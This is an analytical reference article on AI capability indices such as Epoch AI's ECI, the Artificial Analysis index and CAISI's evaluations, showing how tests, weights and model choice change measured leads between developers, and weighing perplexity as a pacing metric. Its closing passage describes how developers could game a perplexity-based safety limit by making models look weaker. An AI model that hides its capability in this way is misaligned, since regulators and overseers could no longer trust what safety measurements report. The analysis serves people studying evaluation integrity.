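A straight trend line is weak evidence that a scale has equal intervals, though people sometimes cite one to defend a unit. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has advanced linearly since September 2024, and CAISI also draws straight trend lines through its frontier models. Such lines make it easy to forecast and to convert a lead into months, but they support equal intervals only if real progress was steady. Spending on AI has grown enormously in these years, so capability could well have accelerated. An increasing transformation of the scale could bend the line upward and still fit the benchmark scores equally well.

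Conversely, anyone can choose a unit that makes progress look steady. Ballou did this with the maths scores of 98,760 American pupils, using a gently curved function to make the median pupil's gain about the same in every grade. The new scale also greatly changed the gaps between pupils. On the original scale, staying at the 90th percentile between second and third grade took 0.95 times as much growth as staying at the 10th, but on the new scale it took 7.9 times as much.

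ECI scores rose by 6 points a year among models that could not reason at length before answering, and by 14 points a year among the reasoning models that followed. Epoch AI sees this as a real acceleration, which is plausible because the reasoning models brought a new method. But stretching the part of the scale below about 137 points by a factor of 14/6 would make the two rates roughly equal, and would more than double the gaps between the models of 2023 and early 2024.

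Agreement with a separate measure would be better evidence than a straight line. If 5 ECI points go with a doubling of the time horizon at every level, the two measures at least agree on which leads are equal, provided we count task length in doublings. Ballou discusses a similar proposal to tie school test scores to an outcome such as later earnings. But each outcome may imply a different unit. A lead that doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete may not double the money it saves a customer.

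## How the design of an index changes the size of a lead

An index's tests, weights and unit can each change the size of a lead. Comparing the same models before and after a publisher revises its index can show how much these choices matter in practice. Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, and the June revision gives the clearest comparison.

### The same models before and after a revision

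At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By mid-June, after updating its index from version 4.0 to 4.1, Artificial Analysis put the lead at 11 points.

| Model | Version 4.0, April | Version 4.1, June | GPT-5.5's lead in April | GPT-5.5's lead in June |
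|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | 3 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 6 | 12 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | 42 | 6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | 8 | 11 |

Both times, GPT-5.5 ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at its maximum. The June announcement doesn't give settings for the other three models, but the model names match. All scores are rounded to whole numbers, so each lead could be off by up to a point.

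The top open-weight models also changed, from Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which tied in April, to DeepSeek V4 Pro and a newcomer, MiniMax M3, which tied in June. A copy of the leaderboard that MEO Advisors made on 7 June, just before the revision, lists MiniMax M3 at 54.7 and GPT-5.5 at 60.2. That lead therefore also doubled, from 5.5 points to 11.

The best open-weight model was about 13 points behind in April 2025. Open-weight models narrowed the gap by 7 points in a year, and the revision then widened it by 5 points, although none of the models in the table had changed.

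The revision mostly separated OpenAI and Anthropic from everyone else, rather than the United States from China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell by only about 5 points, from 61.4 to 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell by a similar amount. Google's Gemini fell by 11 points, as much as China's Kimi.

Artificial Analysis replaced three tests in its index with harder versions and dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because of saturation. According to its version history, tests of agents rose from 25% of the weight to 34%, general tests fell from 25% to 18%, and coding and science each fell from 25% to 24%.

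The new category weights can't explain much of the change. On the old tests, moving 9% of the weight to agents would have added 6 points to GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi only if that lead had been 67 percentage points larger on agent tests than on the others. Since its total lead was 6 points, GPT-5.5 would then have trailed Kimi by about 11 points on average in the other three categories. But it led all three top open-weight models by at least 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by at least 15 on both the physics test CritPt and the coding test Terminal-Bench Hard. Weight changes within categories may have contributed, but most of the change must have come from the new tests.

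The new versions also let models work longer on each task. Terminal-Bench Hard stopped a model after 100 rounds of commands or 1 million input tokens, while its replacement allowed 250 rounds and had no token limit. The limit on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, rose from 100 turns to 250. Higher limits help models that can keep making progress on long tasks, so they may explain part of GPT-5.5's larger lead.

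The old lead was probably too small, since version 4.0 included at least one test that no longer separated the best models, but 11 points isn't necessarily correct either. On the ECI, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 4.1 points behind GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 is 7.7 behind, so Google's deficit is about half of Moonshot AI's. The ratio was also half in version 4.0 (3 points to 6), but three-quarters in version 4.1 (9 to 12). This comparison is rough because of rounding and error in the ECI, but it suggests that version 4.1 put more emphasis on long agentic work, a particular strength of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, than an index of general capability would.

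### Later revisions

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the language models that mark the answers on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. A lead of a point or two can therefore depend on how the tests are marked.

Two larger revisions followed within days of each other in September. In version 4.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis reported that Astra had gained 4 points over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 replaced two tests that together had 15% of the weight, without changing any weights. Artificial Analysis then reported that Fable 5.1 and Astra were tied at 53 and that Astra's gain over Sol had grown to 6 points.

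The contributions below show roughly where the 6 points came from. They are this reference's own calculations from the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 9 September, and the one for AA-Briefcase assumes the current conversion from Elo.

| Component of version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's gain over Sol | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 percentage points | 2.1 |
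| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 percentage points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo points | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 percentage points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |
| Five other tests | 45% | mixed | about 0 |

Artificial Analysis gave avoiding false answers 5% of the weight in its index, but this component produced a third of Astra's gain over Sol, because Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. Five other tests, with nearly half of the weight, together made almost no difference, and Astra did worse than Sol on one of them, GDPval-AA. If Artificial Analysis had given avoiding false answers 10% of the weight and taken the extra 5% from those five tests, Astra would have gained about 8 points.

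The September revisions also reversed the order of some models. In mid-August, Willison quoted scores of 53 for a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 52 for OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, both at maximum effort. On version 4.3, with the same effort setting, the same DeepSeek model scored 36 and Luna scored 38.

Leads at the top also changed in different directions. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September, 13 points more than the new DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3 more than Claude Opus 5. On version 4.3, it led DeepSeek by 17 points and Opus 5 by 2, so no single conversion factor can turn old leads into new ones.

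Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major launches, but decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait. This is a reasonable motive, but when a publisher revises an index just after two rivals have released new models, it may already know how those models score on the tests it chooses. Even a publisher with no favourite may find a test more convincing if it gives the expected result. Revising on a fixed schedule would reduce this risk, but would keep saturated tests in the index for longer.

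Version 5 followed on 27 October, with new or revised tests making up 65% of its weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between proprietary and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12. Such a large jump probably came more from the change in tests than from open-weight models suddenly falling behind. The gap could still reflect a real difference if developers had tuned open-weight models to public tests, because a move to private tests would expose that. But harder tests would widen the gap even without such tuning.

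Few older models had scores on the new version at first. Raschka found matching Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the models in the architecture gallery, but only 15 had version 5.0 totals in early November. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's evaluation

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 shows how much a lead can depend on a few tests within one version of an index. On CAISI's fitted scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI also published the models' scores on nine benchmarks, which anyone can average in different ways. The leads below, in percentage points, are this reference's own calculations from those benchmark scores.

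| Benchmarks and weights | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, with the five domains weighted equally | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| All nine, weighted equally | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, weighted equally | 4.0 | −0.7 |
| Without the same three, with the three remaining domains weighted equally | 4.8 | 0.6 |
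| Only those three, weighted equally | 35.3 | 15.7 |

Three tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), PortBench (program translation) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), account for 89% of GPT-5.5's lead when the domains have equal weight. Without these tests, whether DeepSeek V4 Pro or Opus 4.6 ranks higher depends on the weights.

However, dropping the three tests doesn't make the comparison neutral, because three of the six remaining tests are nearly saturated mathematics contests, on which no lead can be large. Even on these six tests, DeepSeek fails about one and a half times as often as GPT-5.5, with an average failure rate of 12% against 8%.

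### Are the three tests fairer or less fair?

These tests may be the most trustworthy of the nine because developers had little chance to train for them. CAISI calls PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 held-out and uncontaminated. PortBench is not public, and only a limited number of outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The argument is weaker for CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's July report describes as public. DeepSeek's score on it is also partly an estimate.

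DeepSeek's results fit this reading. It trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 34 on PortBench. However, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as DeepSeek, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, against DeepSeek's 74% and 44%. A drop of about 30 points between the two tests is therefore not unique to DeepSeek. PortBench may be harder, though OpenAI could also have tuned its small model to the public test.

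The other reading is that an interested party chose the tests. CAISI built both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and it belongs to the US government, which competes with China over AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasts the widening gap CAISI found with the roughly constant gap on the Artificial Analysis index.

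CAISI says it committed to its test suite beforehand, which would rule out choosing tests because DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly on them. But CAISI had already evaluated earlier DeepSeek models, so it could have known which kinds of task they did badly on, and that could have influenced its choice of tests.

Tests that CAISI didn't build are better evidence of whether the large gaps on hard tasks are real. On ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation developed, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points, about as much as on CAISI's own two tests. Artificial Analysis, a private company, also found in April that open-weight models were furthest behind on hard reasoning and agentic coding. On CritPt, the three best open-weight models scored between 4% and 12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5. The gaps are therefore probably real and not a product of how CAISI writes tests. How much hard tasks should count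 is a separate question, and CAISI's choice of weights produces a large lead. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of the total, based on a single current test.

DeepSeek had an interest too, and it chose the benchmarks on which, by CAISI's reading, its model was only two months behind. But in its own paper DeepSeek puts the model further behind, trailing the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The top of that range is not far from CAISI's eight months, so the two sides disagree less about the lag than it appears from their charts.

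### The assessment of GLM-5.2

A similar dispute arose over Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In its July assessment, CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The size of a lead also depends on which capability is measured. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 in overall capability, but with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. Opus 4.6 came out two months after GPT-5.2, so the American lead over GLM-5.2 looks two months shorter in cyber capability than in overall capability.

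By July, CAISI had added ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to test how well models build attacks on web browsers. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On CAISI's own CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. GPT-5.5's score is nearly twice GLM-5.2's on both tests, which is further evidence that the gap isn't caused by who wrote the tests.

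The ECI also supports CAISI's overall comparison. In Epoch AI's September table, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3, with overlapping intervals. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 score higher, at 155.9 and 157.7, although Z.ai's claim was about coding, not general capability. Two indices with different methods may match a new model to the same older one, even when their leads in points have no common unit.

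### Which models count

A developer's lead depends on which of its models the index includes. CAISI's July results include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not available to the general public. This reference calculated leads over GLM-5.2 from those results, weighting the report's four domains equally. The American lead is 15.6 percentage points with Mythos Preview as the best American model and 12.9 with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's other model in the table, leads by 7.5. In May, CAISI's main chart compared the most capable "publicly released" models of each country, but the July caption omits "publicly released".

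Whether an index should count unreleased models depends on who is using it. A government that wants to know what a rival country could build should count them, while a company choosing a model to buy should not. But counting unreleased models tends to favour whichever country's developers give testers early access, because outsiders can't score a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself.

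Artificial Analysis faced a similar choice in June, when Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60 points but was temporarily unavailable. Anthropic led OpenAI by 5 points with Fable 5 and by 1 point with Opus 4.8, its best available model. The announcement reports both models and marks Fable 5 as unavailable, so a careful reader can work out either lead.

Opus 4.8 also stood in for Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks behind that score. The share varied by test and was only 2% on GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If those tasks carried 8% of the weight and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as on the rest of the index, they contributed about 4.5 points. Counting them as failures would then have lowered Fable 5's score to about 55.5, slightly below Opus 4.8's. On these assumptions, the rule for refusals accounts for almost all of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

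The treatment is defensible because customers with the same fallback get the same mixture. But the score may be too low as a measure of what Fable 5 could do without safeguards.

On the ECI, the size of a lead over OpenAI can depend heavily on whether its "Pro" versions count. When Fable 5 came out, it was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro but 3.8 points ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5. Counting the Pro version makes sense if the aim is to compare each developer's best model. A comparison at similar cost might leave it out, and might also have to exclude some of Anthropic's most expensive settings.

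Models with the same score can differ greatly in cost. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September, but an average task cost $7.63 with Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed Fable 5.2 at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, the most expensive of 73 models. Fable 5.2's lead might be smaller under token limits like CAISI's.

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models also depends on whether a model counts as open-weight before its weights are released. The 12-point gap in October was based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. Until their release, the gap to the best downloadable model was at least 12 points.

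A measured lead can also be wrong because the tester hasn't run a country's best model. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. But in April, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro above it, and Kimi K2.6 also scores higher on the ECI, by 151.0 to 149.2. The difference is small, but the lag of one company's model may differ from the lag of its country.

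### Is the American lead growing or shrinking?

In spring 2026, sources disagreed about the gap between the top American and Chinese models. CAISI found that it was widening, while Artificial Analysis found that it was steady. Stanford HAI wrote in its *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, that the gap had "closed almost completely".

The leads below come from Epoch AI's September table, which puts the scores on one scale. Each lead is the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores among models released by that date.

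| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Lead in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| 13 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

The American lead more than tripled in the 15 months to April 2026, then halved in the next four. The trend depends heavily on the dates compared, because the lead rises with each new American frontier model and falls with each Chinese one. On 22 April, the day before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the lead was 7.6 points.

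The choice of models also affects the size of the lead. Leaving out the Pro versions would reduce the April lead to 7.7 points, but the August lead would remain 5.2 points because it depends on Fable 5. The fall from April to August would then be 2.5 points, which is much smaller than the fall with the Pro versions included and is within the error of the index.

Measured in time rather than points, the American lead was about seven months when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, according to Council on Foreign Relations experts. CAISI's estimate for the same model was similar, at eight months. Their agreement gives some confidence in the rough size of the lead in April, but it can't show whether the lead was growing.

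### Who was first in October and November 2026

Design also affects which developer leads. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on that index. Meanwhile OpenAI led on the ECI, where GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 169.

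The two indices came closer to agreement in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored a record 174 on the ECI, 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, 8 points more than Astra had scored in October.

OpenAI soon responded with GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that the new model was roughly level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI, while Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models on a third composite, made up of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. It put OpenAI first, with GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2.

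| Index | Late October | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Anthropic by 1 point on 27 October, Google from 28 October | Anthropic, with OpenAI second |
| ECI | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level |
| GDPx | Not yet published | OpenAI |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each index covers. Kan and colleagues chose the fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out others, such as government and real estate. They found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, one of their 11 fields. If the fields count equally, software engineering makes up 9% of the result, whereas coding makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index.

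Further down the list, the order changes even more easily. In Epoch AI's September table, only about 2 points separated the best models of the developers ranked third to eighth. Google was fourth in that table, but Artificial Analysis placed it seventh in early September, behind Meta, SpaceX's AI division, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Some of these companies had released new models between the two rankings, but with gaps that small, either a new model or a new test could have moved Google several places.

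## Whether a higher index means greater capability

Even if everyone agreed on the tests, the weights, the unit and the models to include, the model with the highest score might not be the most capable. Whether it is depends partly on what an index is.

### Two readings of an index

On the causal reading, each model has a capability that produces its benchmark scores, and the index estimates that capability, much as a thermometer estimates temperature. On the summary reading, the index is only a combination of its components, like a consumer price index. Inflation of 3% is an average of the price rises of items such as bread and rent, not a hidden force that causes them. Psychometricians call the first kind of measure reflective and the second formative.

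In late October 2026, OpenAI led the ECI while Anthropic and then Google led the Artificial Analysis index. At least one index had the order wrong if both estimate the same underlying capability, but both can be right if they are summaries, just as inflation can be higher for pensioners than for students because the two groups buy different things.

The causal and summary readings also require different evidence. For the causal reading, benchmark scores should rise and fall together, a new benchmark should agree with the old ones, and a more capable model should do better even on tests that nobody prepared it for. Correlation between benchmarks isn't enough, because developers may be improving several separate skills at once. The summary reading requires reasons why these tests and weights suit the index's intended readers. The scores don't have to be correlated, just as a consumer price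 index can include bread and rent even if their prices don't move together.

Epoch AI mostly writes as if a model's capability causes its benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues assume that each AI model has a single number for its capability, as a chess player has an Elo rating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists the ECI as one of four "AI capability metrics". Ho and colleagues are more careful when they discuss the limitations of their 2025 paper, writing that the estimates "may not fully represent general, real-world capabilities". CAISI also describes its scale as an estimate of capability. Artificial Analysis comes closer to treating its index as a summary of scores, because it chooses the weights by hand and defends the index as useful and close to real work, though the name "Intelligence Index" suggests more than a summary.

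A good statistical fit can't settle whether an index measures an underlying capability that causes the benchmark scores or only summarizes those scores with weights drawn from the data. If a capability does cause the scores, the leading model should also tend to be better at work that no benchmark covers, which doesn't follow if the index is only a summary.

### From a score to a capability

The usual inference from an index to a capability has three premises and a conclusion:

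1. The tests sample the abilities that the reader cares about.
2. The scores reflect ability and not preparation for the tests.
3. The index predicts how well models do on work outside it.
4. Therefore, the model with the higher index is more capable.

If an index reliably predicts performance on real work, it matters less whether its tests resemble that work. But predictions based on past models can fail once developers train for the tests.

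### Whether the tests cover the right abilities

Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason why AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Another is that benchmark builders often calibrate difficulty against earlier AI models rather than people. An index of such tests can rank two models correctly without showing whether either is good enough for a job.

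Some benchmarks also have faults. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

The best argument that skills omitted from the index probably correlate with it is that benchmarks in different categories correlate about as strongly as those in the same category. This argument is reasonable for skills that resemble the tested ones, but weaker for skills such as judging which research question is worth asking, because all the evidence comes from tasks that people have found a way to grade.

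Readers who care about one field can also use an index for that field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A company that used the general index to choose a programming model would therefore pick the wrong developer, at least if these benchmarks resemble its work.

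### Ability or preparation

Hong and colleagues compare training a model for a benchmark to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, in that either can raise the score without raising ability as much. The 2025 ECI paper's comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks also tests for this effect. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it in a blog post, paper or video. They left out benchmarks from before 2024 because unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder.

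Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year (the paper gives a sixth). The difference isn't statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark was used to fix the scale.

The test could miss a good deal, because developers can train for a benchmark that they never report. The benchmarks they report also change. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, companies have stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because scores had stopped improving. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. A list of every benchmark that developers have reported is therefore a rough guide to what they are training for now.

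Training for a reported coding benchmark may also raise scores on an unreported one with similar tasks, which shrinks the difference between reported and unreported benchmarks. Comparing them can't distinguish a gain in ability, which would carry over to real programming, from one that carries over only to other benchmarks.

A more serious weakness is that Ho and colleagues compared average capabilities. Suppose four equally capable models take every benchmark, and preparation raises one model's scores on the reported set as much as 4 extra points of capability would. This raises the average score on those benchmarks, so their estimated difficulty falls by about 1 point. The capability estimate is then about 3 points too high for the prepared model and about 1 point too low for each of the others, so the average is unchanged. The errors cancel less exactly in the real data, where many scores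 are missing and the curve isn't a straight line. Still, one developer could have gained several points over its rivals without much effect on the result.

The test is therefore better evidence about the whole field than about any one developer's lead. It would be stronger evidence about leads if it compared reported and unreported benchmarks for each developer separately. Private tests, such as some in CAISI's suite, address the problem more directly, since developers can't train on tasks they haven't seen.

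### Predicting the time horizon

METR's time horizon offers a check from outside the index, because it wasn't among the 38 benchmarks in the paper. Ho and colleagues took the models in METR's data and used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They kept the remaining 40% for validation and report an R² of 0.85, which means that capability accounts for 85% of the variation. With the horizon in minutes, the line is

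time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours. On the public ECI scale, each extra point corresponds to tasks about 17% longer.

Single benchmarks mostly predicted the horizon less well than the combined measure. Twenty of the 38 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, and the other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. The science test GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and all six benchmarks that beat the combined measure had 13 or fewer. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average horizon. This is surprising because SWE-bench Verified tests models on software bugs, and METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

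Combining benchmarks therefore seems to help. But much of the agreement may only reflect that both measures have risen over the years, as with the correlations between benchmarks. A high R² across models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is good evidence that the index can be used to distinguish generations, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to rank two models released in the same month.

Suppose the natural logarithms of the models' horizons have a standard deviation of 1.5. With an R² of 0.85, the typical error is then about 0.58, or a factor of 1.8 in task length. On the fitted line, that factor corresponds to a gap of almost 4 ECI points, which is larger than many leads at the frontier.

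The horizon is also an imperfect standard. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while its long ones need specialised knowledge of machine learning. The horizon therefore reflects coding skill and expertise as well as task length. Part of its agreement with the ECI may come from coding and technical knowledge, which raise scores on both.

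Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, but they differ considerably on when and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration from April on the ECI and a 40% acceleration from October on METR's measure.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

A test of the third premise should ideally use real work. Epoch AI based its tasks on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded the results against the standard they would expect of an employee.

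The first round, in October 2026, gave 11 tasks to six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then reported results for six models in November, including the two at the top of the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the ECI.

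Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference could bias any index that uses language models as judges, as the Artificial Analysis index does.

The 17-point gap is large. If Epoch AI's tasks formed another benchmark on the ECI scale, a model would need about 4 more ECI points to go from 65% to 82% with a slope like ARC-AGI's, or about 11 more with a slope like WeirdML's. The tied index scores would have given a customer with similar work little help in choosing a model.

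The 17-point gap is weaker evidence that the index is wrong. The 2025 fit was typically off by about 10 percentage points on each score. If those errors are independent, two models with the same capability will typically differ by about 14 points on any one benchmark, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The size of the gap also depends on which tasks were used. If the difference between the two models varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap measured on 11 tasks, as in October, would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap would probably be real, but its true size could easily be 5 points or 30.

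Comparing the two rounds raises more doubt about the index. OpenAI's best model at the time of the second round, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 5 ECI points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks. If the rounds are comparable, several months' worth of progress on the index brought no visible improvement on these tasks. Anthropic's average on them rose by 17 percentage points over the same period.

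Epoch AI is a research group, and its work isn't typical of the economy. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues found the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2. They made the tasks with 14 specialised partners to represent fields such as law and chip design. If Anthropic's model does better on one collection of realistic tasks and OpenAI's does better on another, a tie on a general index may be a fair summary, but a law firm or a research group couldn't use it to choose between the models.

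### Perplexity as another yardstick

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to measure perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a metric for comparing developers and as a basis for shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He argues that most modern AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. This is a causal view of capability, but the supposed cause is measured directly instead of being inferred from benchmark scores.

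As it reads a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. If q₁ to qₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and models do not reach a limit on it after a year or two. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

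Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it describes a model only as it stands after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and developers reward good results.

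Loss does not reliably track capability scores among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 would rank above o3 by perplexity because its loss is lower, but it scores only 137, against 149 for o3.

These figures count against perplexity only if the capability scale is itself a good measure. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, and benchmarks consist largely of such tasks, so some of o3's advantage may come more from training on similar tasks than from general ability. This training probably does not explain most of the advantage, since models trained this way also became able to complete much longer tasks.

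Perplexity can also rank models wrongly without any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose a model, Sycamore, answers yes-or-no questions and always gives the right answer a probability of 60%. It gets every question right and has a perplexity of 1.67. Another model, Walnut, gives the right answer a probability of 95% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong but has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 1.15.

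For now, perplexity can't measure one developer's lead over another. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 600 on a text of 1,000 characters, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are about 20 and 11. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference.

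Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of texts for all developers. Somebody would then have to decide how much of it should be code, science or conversation, which is again a choice of weights.

They worry more about gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Ifeng reports that Kaplan shares this concern and thinks developers could very easily make their loss look worse. Leaderboards give companies that want to appear ahead a reason to inflate their benchmark scores, but companies close to an agreed limit have a reason to make their models look weaker than they are.
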